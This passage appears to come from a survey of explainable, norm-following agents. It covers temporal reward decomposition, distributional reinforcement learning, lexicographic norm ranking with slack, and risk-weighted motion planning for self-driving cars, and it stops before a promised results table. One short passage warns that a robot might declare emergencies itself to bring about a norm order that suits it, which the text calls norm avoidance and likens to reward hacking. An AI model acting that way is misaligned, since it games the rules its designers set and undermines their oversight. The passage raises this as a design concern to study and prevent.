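Undiscounted probabilities also have a drawback, because almost any small risk becomes a certainty if a robot works forever. A care robot that crosses the ward on every trip has an 87% chance of injuring someone within a hundred trips. The explanation therefore has to name a period, such as one trip or one shift. A manager and a patient would probably want different periods.

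### When a taxi expects to run out of fuel

The last line of the opening table is nearly the same risk as the first, but it comes ten steps later. A method that keeps the time steps separate can show this. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues developed one in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. For any outcome $o$ a person cares about, it gives the expected outcome $O_h$ at each future step $h$.

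$$O^{\pi}_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big]$$

If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, $O_h$ is the probability that the event happens at step $h$. Suppose that the possible events cannot overlap, that one of them happens at every step, and that event $k$ always has the same reward $r_k$. With $E_{h,k}$ for the probability of event $k$ at step $h$, the action value becomes

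$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{k} r_k\sum_{h}\gamma^{h}E^{\pi}_{h,k}(s,a).$$

Severity, delay and probability are now separate factors, and a person can dispute each without touching the others.

Ruggeri and colleagues learn the expected total $F_h$ over the first $h$ steps, starting from $F_0=0$, instead of learning $O_h$ by taking an action, following the policy for $h$ steps and recording what happens. That method is slow for actions the policy never takes, which an explanation needs for comparison.

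$$F_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,F_h(s,a)+\alpha\big[o+\gamma F_{h-1}(s',a')\big],\qquad O_h=\frac{F_{h+1}-F_h}{\gamma^{h}}$$

Each update uses a single transition, and $a'$ comes from the policy being explained, so an exploring agent can collect the data. With one table entry for each state and action, the estimates converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate decreases suitably. The proof is by induction on the horizon. $F_1$ is an average of immediate outcomes, and once $F_{h-1}$ has converged, $F_h$ has a fixed target. Unlike in drQ, the best action never changes during learning. The discount factor can be 1, the value they used.

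They tested the method on a simulated taxi. It earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Each move burns a unit of fuel, even the one in ten that fails because of traffic. They first trained a near-optimal policy, then learned the probabilities of six events over the next 30 steps.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi probably picks up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drops them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it refuels first, between steps 4 and 12, and picks up the passenger only from about step 18. With 10 units it may still refuel, because it turns towards the gas station if it meets traffic early. It may also fail around step 10. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that an engineer who finds that risk too high could raise the penalty for running out of fuel.

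In another example, more relevant to norms, the taxi moves south rather than east. The probabilities put pickup at about step 2 and drop-off at about step 7, with a roughly 0.5 chance of running out of fuel at step 6. A trip of six or seven moves with no spare fuel would fail about that often, since a single traffic delay is enough. The taxi still prefers south because the eastern route has a similar risk of running out, is longer and includes a stop for fuel.

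An RDX for this choice would have almost no bar for failure, since the two actions barely differ on it. It would correctly explain the choice by shorter driving and earlier rewards, but a passenger who read it would not learn that the taxi has a one-in-two chance of stranding them. Because an RDX shows only differences between options, a person also needs the probabilities themselves to see how dangerous both options are.

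The taxi stops when it runs out of fuel, so it can run out only once, and the probabilities of running out at each step add up to the total risk. Intrusions can happen repeatedly, so adding up their probabilities gives the expected number of intrusions. Using the flag from earlier to count only the first intrusion makes the sum a probability again.

The taxi's world is small enough to calculate the true values, so Ruggeri and colleagues could check the learned estimates against them. The average squared errors were between about 0.000004 and 0.0006, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. But a small average error is easy to achieve when an event is impossible at most steps, and some individual errors were much larger. For running out of fuel, the largest error, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.17 for actions the taxi chose and 0.34 for actions it rejected. Most errors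 were underestimates, which they attribute to starting every estimate at zero. Overestimates are safer for norm violations, so an engineer could probably start the estimates too high instead, so that an undertrained explanation overstates the danger.

The limited horizon can also understate the penalty for a lasting violation. Thirty steps cover a taxi ride, but at a discount factor of 0.99 they include only 26 of the 100 points that the vacuum robot lost for a permanently dirty floor.

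### Postponing a violation or avoiding it

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down 3.52. Split by step, these values are

$$\text{up: } [0,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,3.26],\qquad \text{down: } [0,\,0.95,\,0.90,\,0.86,\,0.81].$$

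Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, and the drone flies down only because the coins come sooner. If penalties replace the rewards, the preference reverses, and the drone accepts one accident of severity 4 to avoid four earlier ones of severity 1. A person might agree with that choice, but probably not because the accident happens later.

Towers and colleagues' network has one output for each of the next $N$ rewards and one for the sum of all later rewards. The target for the first output is the reward the agent has just received. The target for each later output except the last is the discounted prediction for the same reward from the next state, where it is one step nearer. The last output's target is the discounted sum of the next state's last two predictions. As in drQ, all targets use the same next action, the one whose outputs have the highest sum. When they trained only the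 sum, they found that the outputs did not converge to the right values, so an accurate total does not show that the individual outputs are accurate.

The method scales to larger problems than the taxi. Existing DQN agents retrained with it on three Atari games scored 399 in *Breakout*, 1,444 in *Space Invaders* and 2,756 in *Ms. Pac-Man*, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training ran about 10% slower. The *Space Invaders* agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, with high confidence about the next two and less about later ones. Training counts every reward in these games as 1, so the expected reward at a step equals the probability of receiving one. This also discards the size of the reward, so an agent trained this way could not tell a minor injury from a serious one.

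In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the difference in expected rewards between firing now and doing nothing spiked in favour of firing, then spiked the opposite way, and then stayed at zero, because doing nothing now only delays the shot. For a robot, this pattern would distinguish an action that postpones an injury from one that prevents it. If the injury is only postponed, the two spikes nearly cancel when added up, leaving a small advantage for delay that comes entirely from the discount factor.

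### Whether violations happen together

An explanation can give a probability, a severity and a time for every norm and still omit important information about how the violations are related. Suppose a shortcut gives the care robot a 10% chance of injuring someone and a 10% chance of delivering late. The chance of at least one violation is 20% minus the chance of both, so the two separate probabilities are not enough to calculate it.

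| Relation between the violations | Both | Injury only | Lateness only | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together, as when the robot is late because it hit someone | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 1% | 9% | 9% | 19% |
| Never together, as when it is either fast and careless or slow and careful | 0% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Every row has the same expected cost, $0.1\times100+0.1\times6=10.6$, and the same bar for each norm. But if a nurse asks how often the robot completes a trip without a violation, the correct answer is 90% in one row and 80% in another.

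The answer requires the whole distribution of outcomes. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns how likely each possible total reward is, instead of an average. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, combined this with reward decomposition by learning one distribution for each source of reward. They acknowledge that the sources usually depend on each other, but they combine the distributions as if they were independent because modelling the dependence worked much worse in their experiments. Their method helped the agent beat a strong baseline on six Atari games. In the care robot's case, assuming independence would always produce the middle row, however the sources actually depend on each other.

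Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, keep the dependence. Their network produces samples, each of which is one possible future with a total for every source of reward. To train it, they take samples $\mathbf{Z}$ for the next state and form targets

$$\mathbf{Y}=\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\mathbf{Z},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ lists the rewards just received. They then adjust the network until its own samples match the targets as a group. Each sample stays in one piece, so if injuries and delays happen in the same futures, they appear in the same samples. An engineer could fill in the table above by counting.

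They prove that exact updates of this kind converge to the true joint distribution when the policy is fixed. While the agent is still improving its policy, they prove convergence only for the expected total, which is a reason to wait until training has ended before learning the distribution used in an explanation. They report accurate joint distributions in games with related rewards. *Foundations of Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds computationally practical algorithms with convergence guarantees. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) allows a different discount for each reward, so a designer could discount dirt more heavily than injuries.

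A distribution also solves part of the discounting problem. If a norm's reward is never positive, its total for a run is negative exactly when the robot broke the norm, however late. The share of runs with a negative total is therefore the true probability of a violation. In practice, a network's samples are seldom exactly zero, so the engineer has to choose a cut-off, and the discounted total for a late violation may be too close to zero to count. Rare violations are even harder to detect, since 200 samples for the private rooms, with their 0.1% chance of injury, would contain an average of 0.2 injuries.

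### One result or the average of many

The distribution shows what may happen, but someone still has to decide how good it is. Someone who wants as many trouble-free trips as possible prefers violations that coincide, while someone who minds a very bad trip more than two fairly bad ones prefers them on separate trips. If badness is the square of the total harm, as in the earlier example, the expected badness is $0.1\times106^2=1123.6$ when violations always coincide and $0.1\times100^2+0.1\times6^2=1003.6$ when they never do.

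Multi-objective planning has names for the two formulas given earlier. The utility of the expected result, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, is the scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion, and the expected utility of the result, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, is the expected scalarised returns (ESR) criterion. Under SER the three rows of the table are equally good, because only the average harm counts. Under ESR they can differ, and *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes ESR as naturally risk-aware.

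Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference between SER and ESR with a commuter. If only the total travel time over the year matters, an early day makes up for a late one, and SER is the right criterion. If the commuter has to be at work on time every day, an early arrival can't make up for a late one, so each journey has to count separately, as it does under ESR.

ESR suits a person who lives through a single outcome, even if the robot makes thousands of trips. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* recommends SER when the same user benefits from a policy many times and the results add up, and ESR when the policy runs only a few times or each run serves a different user. A ward manager may reasonably think in yearly averages, but a patient in the corridor may meet the robot only once. ESR is still an average over what might happen to her, so it doesn't guarantee a good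 outcome, but it does make the robot weigh the full severity of the injury to one person before it sets off.

Even so, planners have mostly used SER. Hayes and Verstraeten (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, say that researchers have largely overlooked ESR. They propose comparing options by their distributions when the user's exact utility function is unknown. One option is certainly better than another if its chance of staying under each level of harm is at least as high, and higher for some level. Neither of the care robot's options passes this test against the other. The ward has a 98% chance of no harm, against zero for the private rooms, but the rooms have a 99.9% chance of avoiding an injury, against 98% for the ward. The choice therefore depends on the user's attitude to rare, severe harm, which a measure such as CVaR can express.

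Harm can also build up within a trip or over several trips. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a criterion that applies the utility at each step before summing. In their car example, the danger of injury grows steeply with the force of an impact, but many light bumps do not add up to one heavy crash. They then simulate a company with three workers of different skill and three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, which causes harm at doses above roughly 25 a day or 400 a month.

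When the software judged each day separately, it kept every worker on the task that suited their skill. This respected the daily limit on average, but the most experienced worker absorbed about 17.5 a day, or 525 a month. Under ESR, the schedule rotated people so that everyone's monthly total stayed near 400, though some days exceeded the daily limit. Under SER, it protected two workers but not the third, who was the least experienced. A heuristic that combined all three criteria left the same worker unprotected even more often, which Mertens and colleagues take as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. They call the example a simplified proof of concept, and part of the result comes from their utility curve, which flattens at high doses, so further exposure for someone already far above the limit hardly changes the utility.

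Reward decomposition can no longer split the value by norm when the utility is not a weighted sum. For example, if an injury with a harm of 100 and a late delivery with a harm of 6 coincide, the squared harm is $106^2=11{,}236$. The injury alone accounts for 10,000 and the lateness for 36. The remaining 1,200 comes from the two occurring together, so an accurate chart would need a separate bar for the combination.

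The harm the robot has already done also affects its choices. If it has done harm of 10 on this trip, an intrusion of severity 3 raises the squared harm by $13^2-10^2=69$, while on a trip without earlier harm it would add only 9. The robot might therefore avoid a room that it would have entered an hour earlier, and a nurse who saw only the robot's two current options could not explain the change.

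## A shopping robot that ranks its norms instead of weighing them

With weighted sums, squared harms or yearly averages, avoiding enough of one harm can justify causing another. Some people would object that no number of punctual deliveries makes up for an injury. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a robot that can rank its norms, so that lower ones never outweigh higher ones, and that answers questions about its choices.

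The robot runs errands in ShopWorld, a simulated shop. In the fullest example, the shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It can pick things up, put them down, buy them or leave, even with goods it hasn't paid for. Its two norms are written in the same temporal logic as the vacuum robot's, where $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true now or at some later step.

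| Norm, for each object $x$ | Formula | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Do not leave with $x$ unpaid | $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{leftStore}\wedge\textit{holding}(x)\wedge\neg\textit{bought}(x))$ | 1 |
| Leave with $x$ | $\mathbf{F}\,(\textit{leftStore}\wedge\textit{holding}(x))$ | 0 |

The robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

### Priorities, and weights within a priority

Each norm $i$ has a priority $z_i$ and a weight $w_i$. A plan breaks norm $i$ for $v_i$ objects, and it has a separate total for each priority $k$.

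$$V_k=\sum_{i:\,z_i=k} w_i\,v_i$$

The robot compares plans on the highest-priority norms first and considers the next priority only if the plans are tied. Weights matter only between norms of the same priority. If the robot can obey either norm A or both B and C, all of the same priority, it chooses A only if A's weight is larger than the weights of B and C combined.

The 2018 vacuum planner penalized every step of a violation and discounted later penalties. In ShopWorld a violation counts once per object, without discounting, so the length of a time step and the discount factor no longer affect the decision. The drawback is that duration doesn't count, so a vacuum robot with this kind of norm would have no reason to clean a floor that had already been dirty for a minute.

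### A question about the watch

The owner can ask why something was true of the robot's behaviour. The software first checks that it was true. If the owner asks why the robot didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses. The software then checks whether the robot could have acted otherwise. If the owner asks why it didn't buy everything, the robot replies that this was impossible. If the robot could have acted otherwise, the software adds a new norm, ranked above all the others, that requires the opposite of what the owner asked about. It then plans again and compares the new plan with what the robot did.

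Suppose the owner asks why the robot didn't leave the shop with everything. The best plan for doing so was to pick up the glasses and the watch, buy only the watch and walk out. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, "but that would have violated more important rules". If the owner asks for details, the robot describes this plan and says that it would have left with glasses it had not bought, and that this is worse than leaving without the watch.

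This may confuse the owner, since the robot did buy the glasses. Buying the glasses and stealing the watch would have been just as bad and closer to what the robot did, but the algorithm does not take that similarity into account. The robot handles ties better when the owner asks about one directly. If the owner asks why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have avoided buying them without breaking a more important rule, because buying the watch would have been equally good.

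Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues tested these dialogues on 89 people in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019). One group read the dialogues as described, another read vague answers such as "The alternative was impossible", and a third read answers that quoted the formulas in clumsy English. The first group rated their understanding of the robot and its way of deciding higher. They also trusted it more than the group with the clumsy answers did, but the difference from the group with vague answers was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The 2020 paper warns against taking this as support for the explanation algorithm, since the versions differed mainly in their wording. Participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the robot would do.

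### What chance would change

The planner can handle chance because it compares the expected satisfaction of the norms at each priority, but the explanations can't. They compare the robot's course with a single alternative, and under chance a plan has many possible courses. In the 2019 paper, Kasenberg and colleagues say that the software might need to generate many alternatives. In their slides for the 2020 paper, they mention a probability distribution as another option. They leave open what a robot should say when it has broken a norm badly through bad luck, and call for experiments with people to find out.

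ShopWorld's answers would fail for the care robot. Suppose it waits for the ward to empty, and a nurse asks why the medicine was late. A ShopWorld-style answer would be that arriving on time would have broken a more important rule. But the robot could also have gone through the private rooms, where 999 trips out of 1,000 injure nobody.

Suppose the robot goes through the rooms and knocks a patient over. Waiting would have led to a better outcome, even if going through the rooms was the right choice under the robot's norms. The 2019 system has no sentence for this case because it assumes that the robot's course of action is always at least as good as the alternative.

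### Ranking injury, lateness and privacy

Suppose the care robot ranks injury first, lateness second and privacy third. Waiting is the only option with no risk of injury, so the robot waits. This makes the medicine certain to be late, but it removes a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury. The robot would wait even if that risk were one in a billion.

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) consider a strict order too rigid because it can't accept a minimal risk in exchange for a large saving. Their planner allows some slack on each objective. It starts with all actions and goes through the objectives in order. For each objective $i$, it keeps only the actions whose value on $i$ is close enough to that of the best remaining action.

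$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s)\;:\;\max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\eta_i\Big\}$$

With a slack of 0.5 percentage points on injury and none on the other norms, the care robot goes through the rooms. It rejects the ward because the injury risk there is 2 points above the lowest. The rooms and waiting both remain, and the robot chooses the rooms because they do better on lateness. It never compares the two on privacy.

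| Slack on injury (percentage points) | Options left after injury | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Waiting | Wait |
| 0.1 to just under 2 | Rooms, waiting | Go through the rooms |
| 2 or more | All three | Cross the ward |

Unlike a cap, slack is relative to the safest option. If every option became one percentage point riskier, a 0.5% cap would rule out all of them, while a slack of 0.5 points would still lead the robot to the rooms. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* recommends ranking when a designer wants an agent to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how much safety the environment allows.

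A slack of 0.5 points can apply to each decision or to the robot's whole future, and the robot chooses differently in the two cases. If the robot may lose $\eta_i$ at every decision, the discounted losses can add up to $\eta_i/(1-\gamma)$. Wray and colleagues therefore set $\eta_i=(1-\gamma)\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the total loss the designer accepts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a total of 0.5 points allows a loss of only 0.005 points per decision, so the care robot waits. If it may instead lose 0.5 points at every decision, the total could reach 50 points, or half an expected injury. Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst case that designers can relax in practice.

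Their planner also lets the order depend on the situation. In their test, a semi-autonomous car can drive itself only on larger roads. While the driver is alert, the planner ranks travel time first but accepts up to 10 seconds of extra travel time to use roads where the car can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, it ranks the driver's fatigue first and chooses longer routes on which the car can drive itself. Ranking took little extra computing time. On the largest map, part of New York City, the ranked planner took 16,219 seconds, compared with 14,522 for a weighted sum.

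A care robot could similarly rank being on time above privacy only in an emergency. Its explanation would then have to give the order that applied at the time. The designer would also have to prevent the robot from bringing about the conditions that suit it, for example by declaring emergencies itself. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this kind of problem norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward.

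### Learning with a ranking

An agent can also learn by trial and error to follow a ranking. The method in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* learns a separate action value for each reward, as drQ does, but uses a different next action in the update.

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r_i+\gamma_i\max_{a'\in\Delta_i(s')}Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\Delta_i(s')$ is the set of actions that remain after the agent has applied the norms ranked above norm $i$. In the corridor example, where the robot must either intrude or be late, a robot that ranks lateness first learns a lateness penalty of 0. It then considers only the actions that avoid lateness, so it learns a privacy penalty of 3. HRA got the privacy penalty wrong because it chose the best action for privacy from all the actions.

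The robot needs some slack while it learns, because two equally safe options will have slightly different estimates. Without slack, it would choose by that random difference and never consider the second norm. The paper proves that the agent learns the strictly ranked policy if the slack is positive but smaller than every difference between two actions' true values. We usually can't know that limit in advance. With a larger slack, the paper guarantees only that the losses on the first two rewards stay bounded.

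Larger slack also makes the learned values unsuitable for explanations. The update for injury assumes that the robot will take the safest action at every later step, but the robot may use its slack. Before entering a wing where it will choose the private rooms, the care robot would estimate its chance of injury as zero instead of the real 0.1%, because it could wait there. An engineer can avoid this by keeping the final policy fixed and relearning the values for it.

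Choosing the size of the slack is another problem. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier methods because their thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning, and proposes a method that balances the objectives without thresholds. Slack is easier to set in percentage points, since a ward manager can judge whether a 0.5-point increase in the chance of injury is acceptable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting slack as a share of the best value if the scale is unknown. This wouldn't help the care robot, because waiting has no risk of injury, so the best value is zero and so is any share of it.

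The top-ranked objective can be the worst single cost instead of the total. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) presents a planner that first minimises the expected worst single cost of a journey, then allows a small slack in that value to reduce other costs. A robot with this planner could rank its worst moment near a patient above the length of the trip. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein apply ranking with slack to the side effects of an agent's task, using a penalty that the agent learns from feedback.

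### Why reward bars give the wrong reason

An RDX can misrepresent a robot that ranks its norms, as it did with the cap on injuries, because the robot never calculates a total. With the severities from the original table (100, 6 and 3), going through the rooms scores 6 better than waiting on lateness, 3 worse on privacy and 0.1 worse on injury. The MSX sets lateness against privacy, so a nurse reading it would conclude that punctuality outweighed the intrusion, and that the robot would have waited if the intrusion had been bad enough. In fact, the robot ranks punctuality above privacy and would have gone through a hundred private rooms to arrive on time.

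The bars also wouldn't show that injury affected the choice. The injury difference is just 0.1, but the robot considered the rooms only because it was within the slack. If the rooms' risk had been 0.6%, the injury difference would have been 0.6. The MSX would still have favoured the rooms, but the robot would have waited.

A better explanation names the first norm on which the two options differ by more than the slack. In the comparison between the rooms and the ward, that norm is injury.

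> I did not cross the ward because crossing had a 2% chance of injuring someone. The safest option had no such risk, and I accept at most 0.5 percentage points more than that.

For the rooms against waiting, it is lateness.

> Going through the rooms raised the chance of injury by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the limit I accept. Waiting would have made the medicine late.

This is close to ShopWorld's last answer, which names one violation and another, less important one, but it also gives the chances and the slack. A person can dispute the 2%, the 0.5 points or the order of the norms.

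Comparing only two options can still mislead, because the slack is measured from the safest option available. Suppose there is also a service lift, which is punctual and private but has a 0.55% chance of injury. The robot rules it out because it is 0.55 points riskier than waiting, and goes through the rooms. If waiting becomes impossible, the rooms are the safest option and the lift is only 0.45 points riskier, which is within the slack. The lift ties with the rooms on lateness and wins on privacy, so the robot takes it. The choice between the rooms and the lift therefore depends on whether waiting is possible, even though the robot waits in neither case. An explanation of why it rejected the lift has to mention waiting, even if the nurse asked only about the lift and the rooms.

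### Can a large weight stand in for a rank?

Kasenberg and colleagues point out that weights could imitate priorities if each higher norm weighed more than all the lower ones together. They prefer priorities because priorities are easier to specify and the designer may not know how many objects there will be. They also want to preserve the distinction between norms that can be traded off and norms that can't, particularly for safety and morality.

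In ShopWorld a large enough weight works because the robot either steals something or doesn't, so the smallest possible difference on the top norm is one theft. When outcomes are uncertain, that difference can be as small as the smallest difference in risk. Waiting beats the ward only if the severity of injury $w$ satisfies $0.02\,w>6$, or $w>300$. It also beats the private rooms only if $0.001\,w+3>6$, or $w>3{,}000$. If the rooms have a chance of injury $p$, the requirement is $w>3/p$.

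| Chance of injury in the private rooms | Severity of injury needed for the robot to wait |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Above 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Above 30,000 |
| 0.001% | Above 300,000 |
| One in a million | Above 3,000,000 |

If an engineer knows every option and every probability, there is always a weight large enough to give the same choice as the ranking. It has to exceed the largest possible gain on the lower norms divided by the smallest nonzero difference on the top norm. But that weight may not work in another building, or in the same building on another day, when the options and probabilities are different. A large weight also magnifies errors in the estimated probabilities. At a severity of 3,000,000, an error of one in a million in the estimated chance of injury changes the total by 3, as much as committing one intrusion.

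*Beyond Scalar Rewards* traces the problem to an axiom of expected utility theory called continuity. If a person prefers $p$ to $q$ and $q$ to $r$, continuity requires some gamble between $p$ and $r$ that is exactly as good as $q$. Let $p$ be a punctual trip without harm, $q$ a late delivery and $r$ an injury. A weighted sum allows such a gamble, since at a severity of 100, a 6% chance of injury is as bad as certain lateness. Strict priority allows none, because any chance of injury above zero is worse than lateness and a zero chance is better. The paper proposes an axiom, Safety First, under which even the smallest chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe one. Preferences that satisfy this axiom need two numbers, which the agent compares in order.

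*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a single reward that depends only on the current step cannot express most tasks with several objectives. Wray and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which no choice of weights singles out the ranked policy, because the order of the objectives changes between states while the weights stay fixed.

Slack is also hard to imitate with a weighted sum. If a robot using a weighted sum accepts a 0.5% chance of injury to avoid a short delay, it will accept a larger chance to avoid a long one. A robot using slack accepts the same chance in both cases, because it considers injury before delay.

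### Should some norms be beyond price?

The main argument for strict priority is that some norms should never be traded off against less important ones. With the vacuum robot's weights, 8,000 interrupted phone calls are as bad as one injury, so the planner would accept an injury to prevent 8,001 interruptions. Raising the weight on injury only raises the number of interruptions needed. A ranking also needs no severities, which are difficult to agree on. A ward's staff could probably agree that avoiding injury takes priority over avoiding lateness long before they agreed on how many late deliveries equal an injury.

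Defenders of weights can reply that people accept such trade-offs all the time. A hospital that moves patients between wards for convenience or to save money exposes them to a small risk of injury, and nobody proposes to stop moving them. If the severity of injury is 30,000, the robot still won't go through the rooms to avoid being late when the risk is above 0.01%, but it can ignore smaller risks. Anyone who rejects all such trade-offs would have to accept late medicine whenever delivering it on time carries any extra risk.

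The main argument against strict priority is that, when outcomes are uncertain, two options almost never have exactly the same risk, so the robot's choice depends almost entirely on the top-ranked norm and the others hardly matter. A robot near people always has some chance of hurting someone, even if it stands still in a corridor, because a patient could trip over it. If standing by the wall lowered that chance by one in ten million compared with standing by the door, the robot would choose the wall, even if it blocked the entrance to a private room all day.

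*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which an agent had to reach a goal on a grid with unsafe squares, with a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. One of the learners that ranked their objectives was the safest of all the agents tested but never earned any reward. Two other ranked learners were about as safe as two of the three competing methods and earned more reward than either, so ranking does not always prevent an agent from earning reward.

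The same paper reports a different problem at a simulated road junction, where avoiding collisions was too difficult for any of the agents. They all collided about as often as one that acted at random. The ranked learners then optimised their second objective, reaching the destination, and the paper calls this failing gracefully. For a robot among people, it might be better to stop and call for help, because a robot that has learned nothing useful about injury will treat all its options as equally safe.

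Slack weakens the case against strict priority, but it makes the robot ignore small risks. The robot will use the whole allowance for even a tiny gain on a lower norm, and may use it for no gain. In the algorithm from *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, the agent picks at random among the actions that remain after the last norm. With a slack of 0.5 percentage points, it would be equally likely to choose either of two equally punctual and private corridors with injury risks of 0% and 0.4%. A designer could fix this by comparing the remaining options again on injury, without slack, before the random pick. Small risks also add up. At 0.1% per trip, the robot has about a 63% chance of injuring someone in a thousand trips.

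A designer can also rank fewer norms by using ShopWorld's combination of priorities and weights. The care robot could then put injury first and weigh lateness against privacy below it. With a slack of 0.5 points and the severities from the original table, the robot would go through one private room (3) to avoid being late (6) but would be late rather than go through three (9), a distinction the full ranking cannot make.

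Sometimes the robot waits because its top norm leaves out the harm of waiting, such as the injury that late medicine can cause a patient. If waiting had a 0.2% chance of causing such an injury, and the norm counted it, the private rooms would be the safest option and a robot following the strict order would choose them. The vacuum robot's norm covered harm from inaction, since it prohibited both injuring humans and allowing them to be injured.

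## A vehicle planner that weighs the risk to each road user

The care robot's table has one column for injury, regardless of who gets hurt. A single column would hide much of a driving decision, because a small change of course can move risk from one person to another. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a self-driving car between a truck and a cyclist. Moving closer to the cyclist endangers the cyclist, while moving closer to the truck endangers the people in the car.

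*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) presents a planner that estimates these risks separately for each road user. Most of the numbers come from Geisslinger's dissertation.

### Collision probability and harm for each person

Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of possible paths for the next two seconds. For every path $u$ and road user $i$, it multiplies the probability $p_i$ of a collision by the harm $H_i$ the collision would do to that person. It does this for each moment $t$ and keeps the highest result.

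$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts the movements of other road users. For each moment, the network gives a most likely position and a normal distribution around it, and the planner calculates how much of that distribution would overlap with the car.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury, which Geisslinger and colleagues estimated from US crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$ and velocities $\mathbf{v}_A$ and $\mathbf{v}_B$, which include their directions, the change for A and the resulting harm are

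$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_A-\mathbf{v}_B\rVert,\qquad H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}} .$$

The $c$ terms are constants fitted to the crash records, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which side of the vehicle is hit. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, and the car is moving 5 metres per second faster. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. Pedestrians and cyclists also have their own constants, which give more harm for the same change in speed. The model ignores age, gender and damage to property.

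### Four principles in one cost

The planner first rejects paths that are physically impossible, that lead to a collision, or that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It scores the rest with a cost that includes speed and the risks to all $N$ road users. Three of the principles for distributing risk each have their own cost term.

$$J_B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\text{average of }|R_i-R_j|\text{ over all pairs},\qquad J_M=\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\kappa}$$

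The Bayes principle ($J_B$) keeps total risk low. The equality principle ($J_E$) penalises differences in risk between people. The maximin principle ($J_M$) penalises the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. Because this cost leaves out probability, it uses an exponent $\kappa$ of at least 1 to bring it closer to the other two costs, which are usually tiny. A responsibility principle then reduces the weight on the risk to people who helped cause it, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

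$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{N}\sum_i r_iR_i,\qquad 0\le r_i<1$$

This is the dissertation's version. The 2022 paper does not divide the last term by $N$. Without the division, if there are two road users and one has a responsibility $r_i$ of 0.6, the Bayes and responsibility terms together would multiply that person's risk by $0.5-0.6=-0.1$ and so reward the car for endangering them. Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly wanted to rule this out, and the division does so.

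They tested the planner with equal weights. For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey in which people chose between two ways of distributing risk over two strangers. He kept the answers of 247 people and calculated the weights that best fitted each person's nine choices. The average weights were 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin.

### What the simulations found

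Geisslinger ran the planner on 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. He compared the combined planner with versions that used one principle each, a selfish version that minimised only the car's own risk, and a baseline that ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the car, so he left out the responsibility principle. The table gives the total harm from all accidents.

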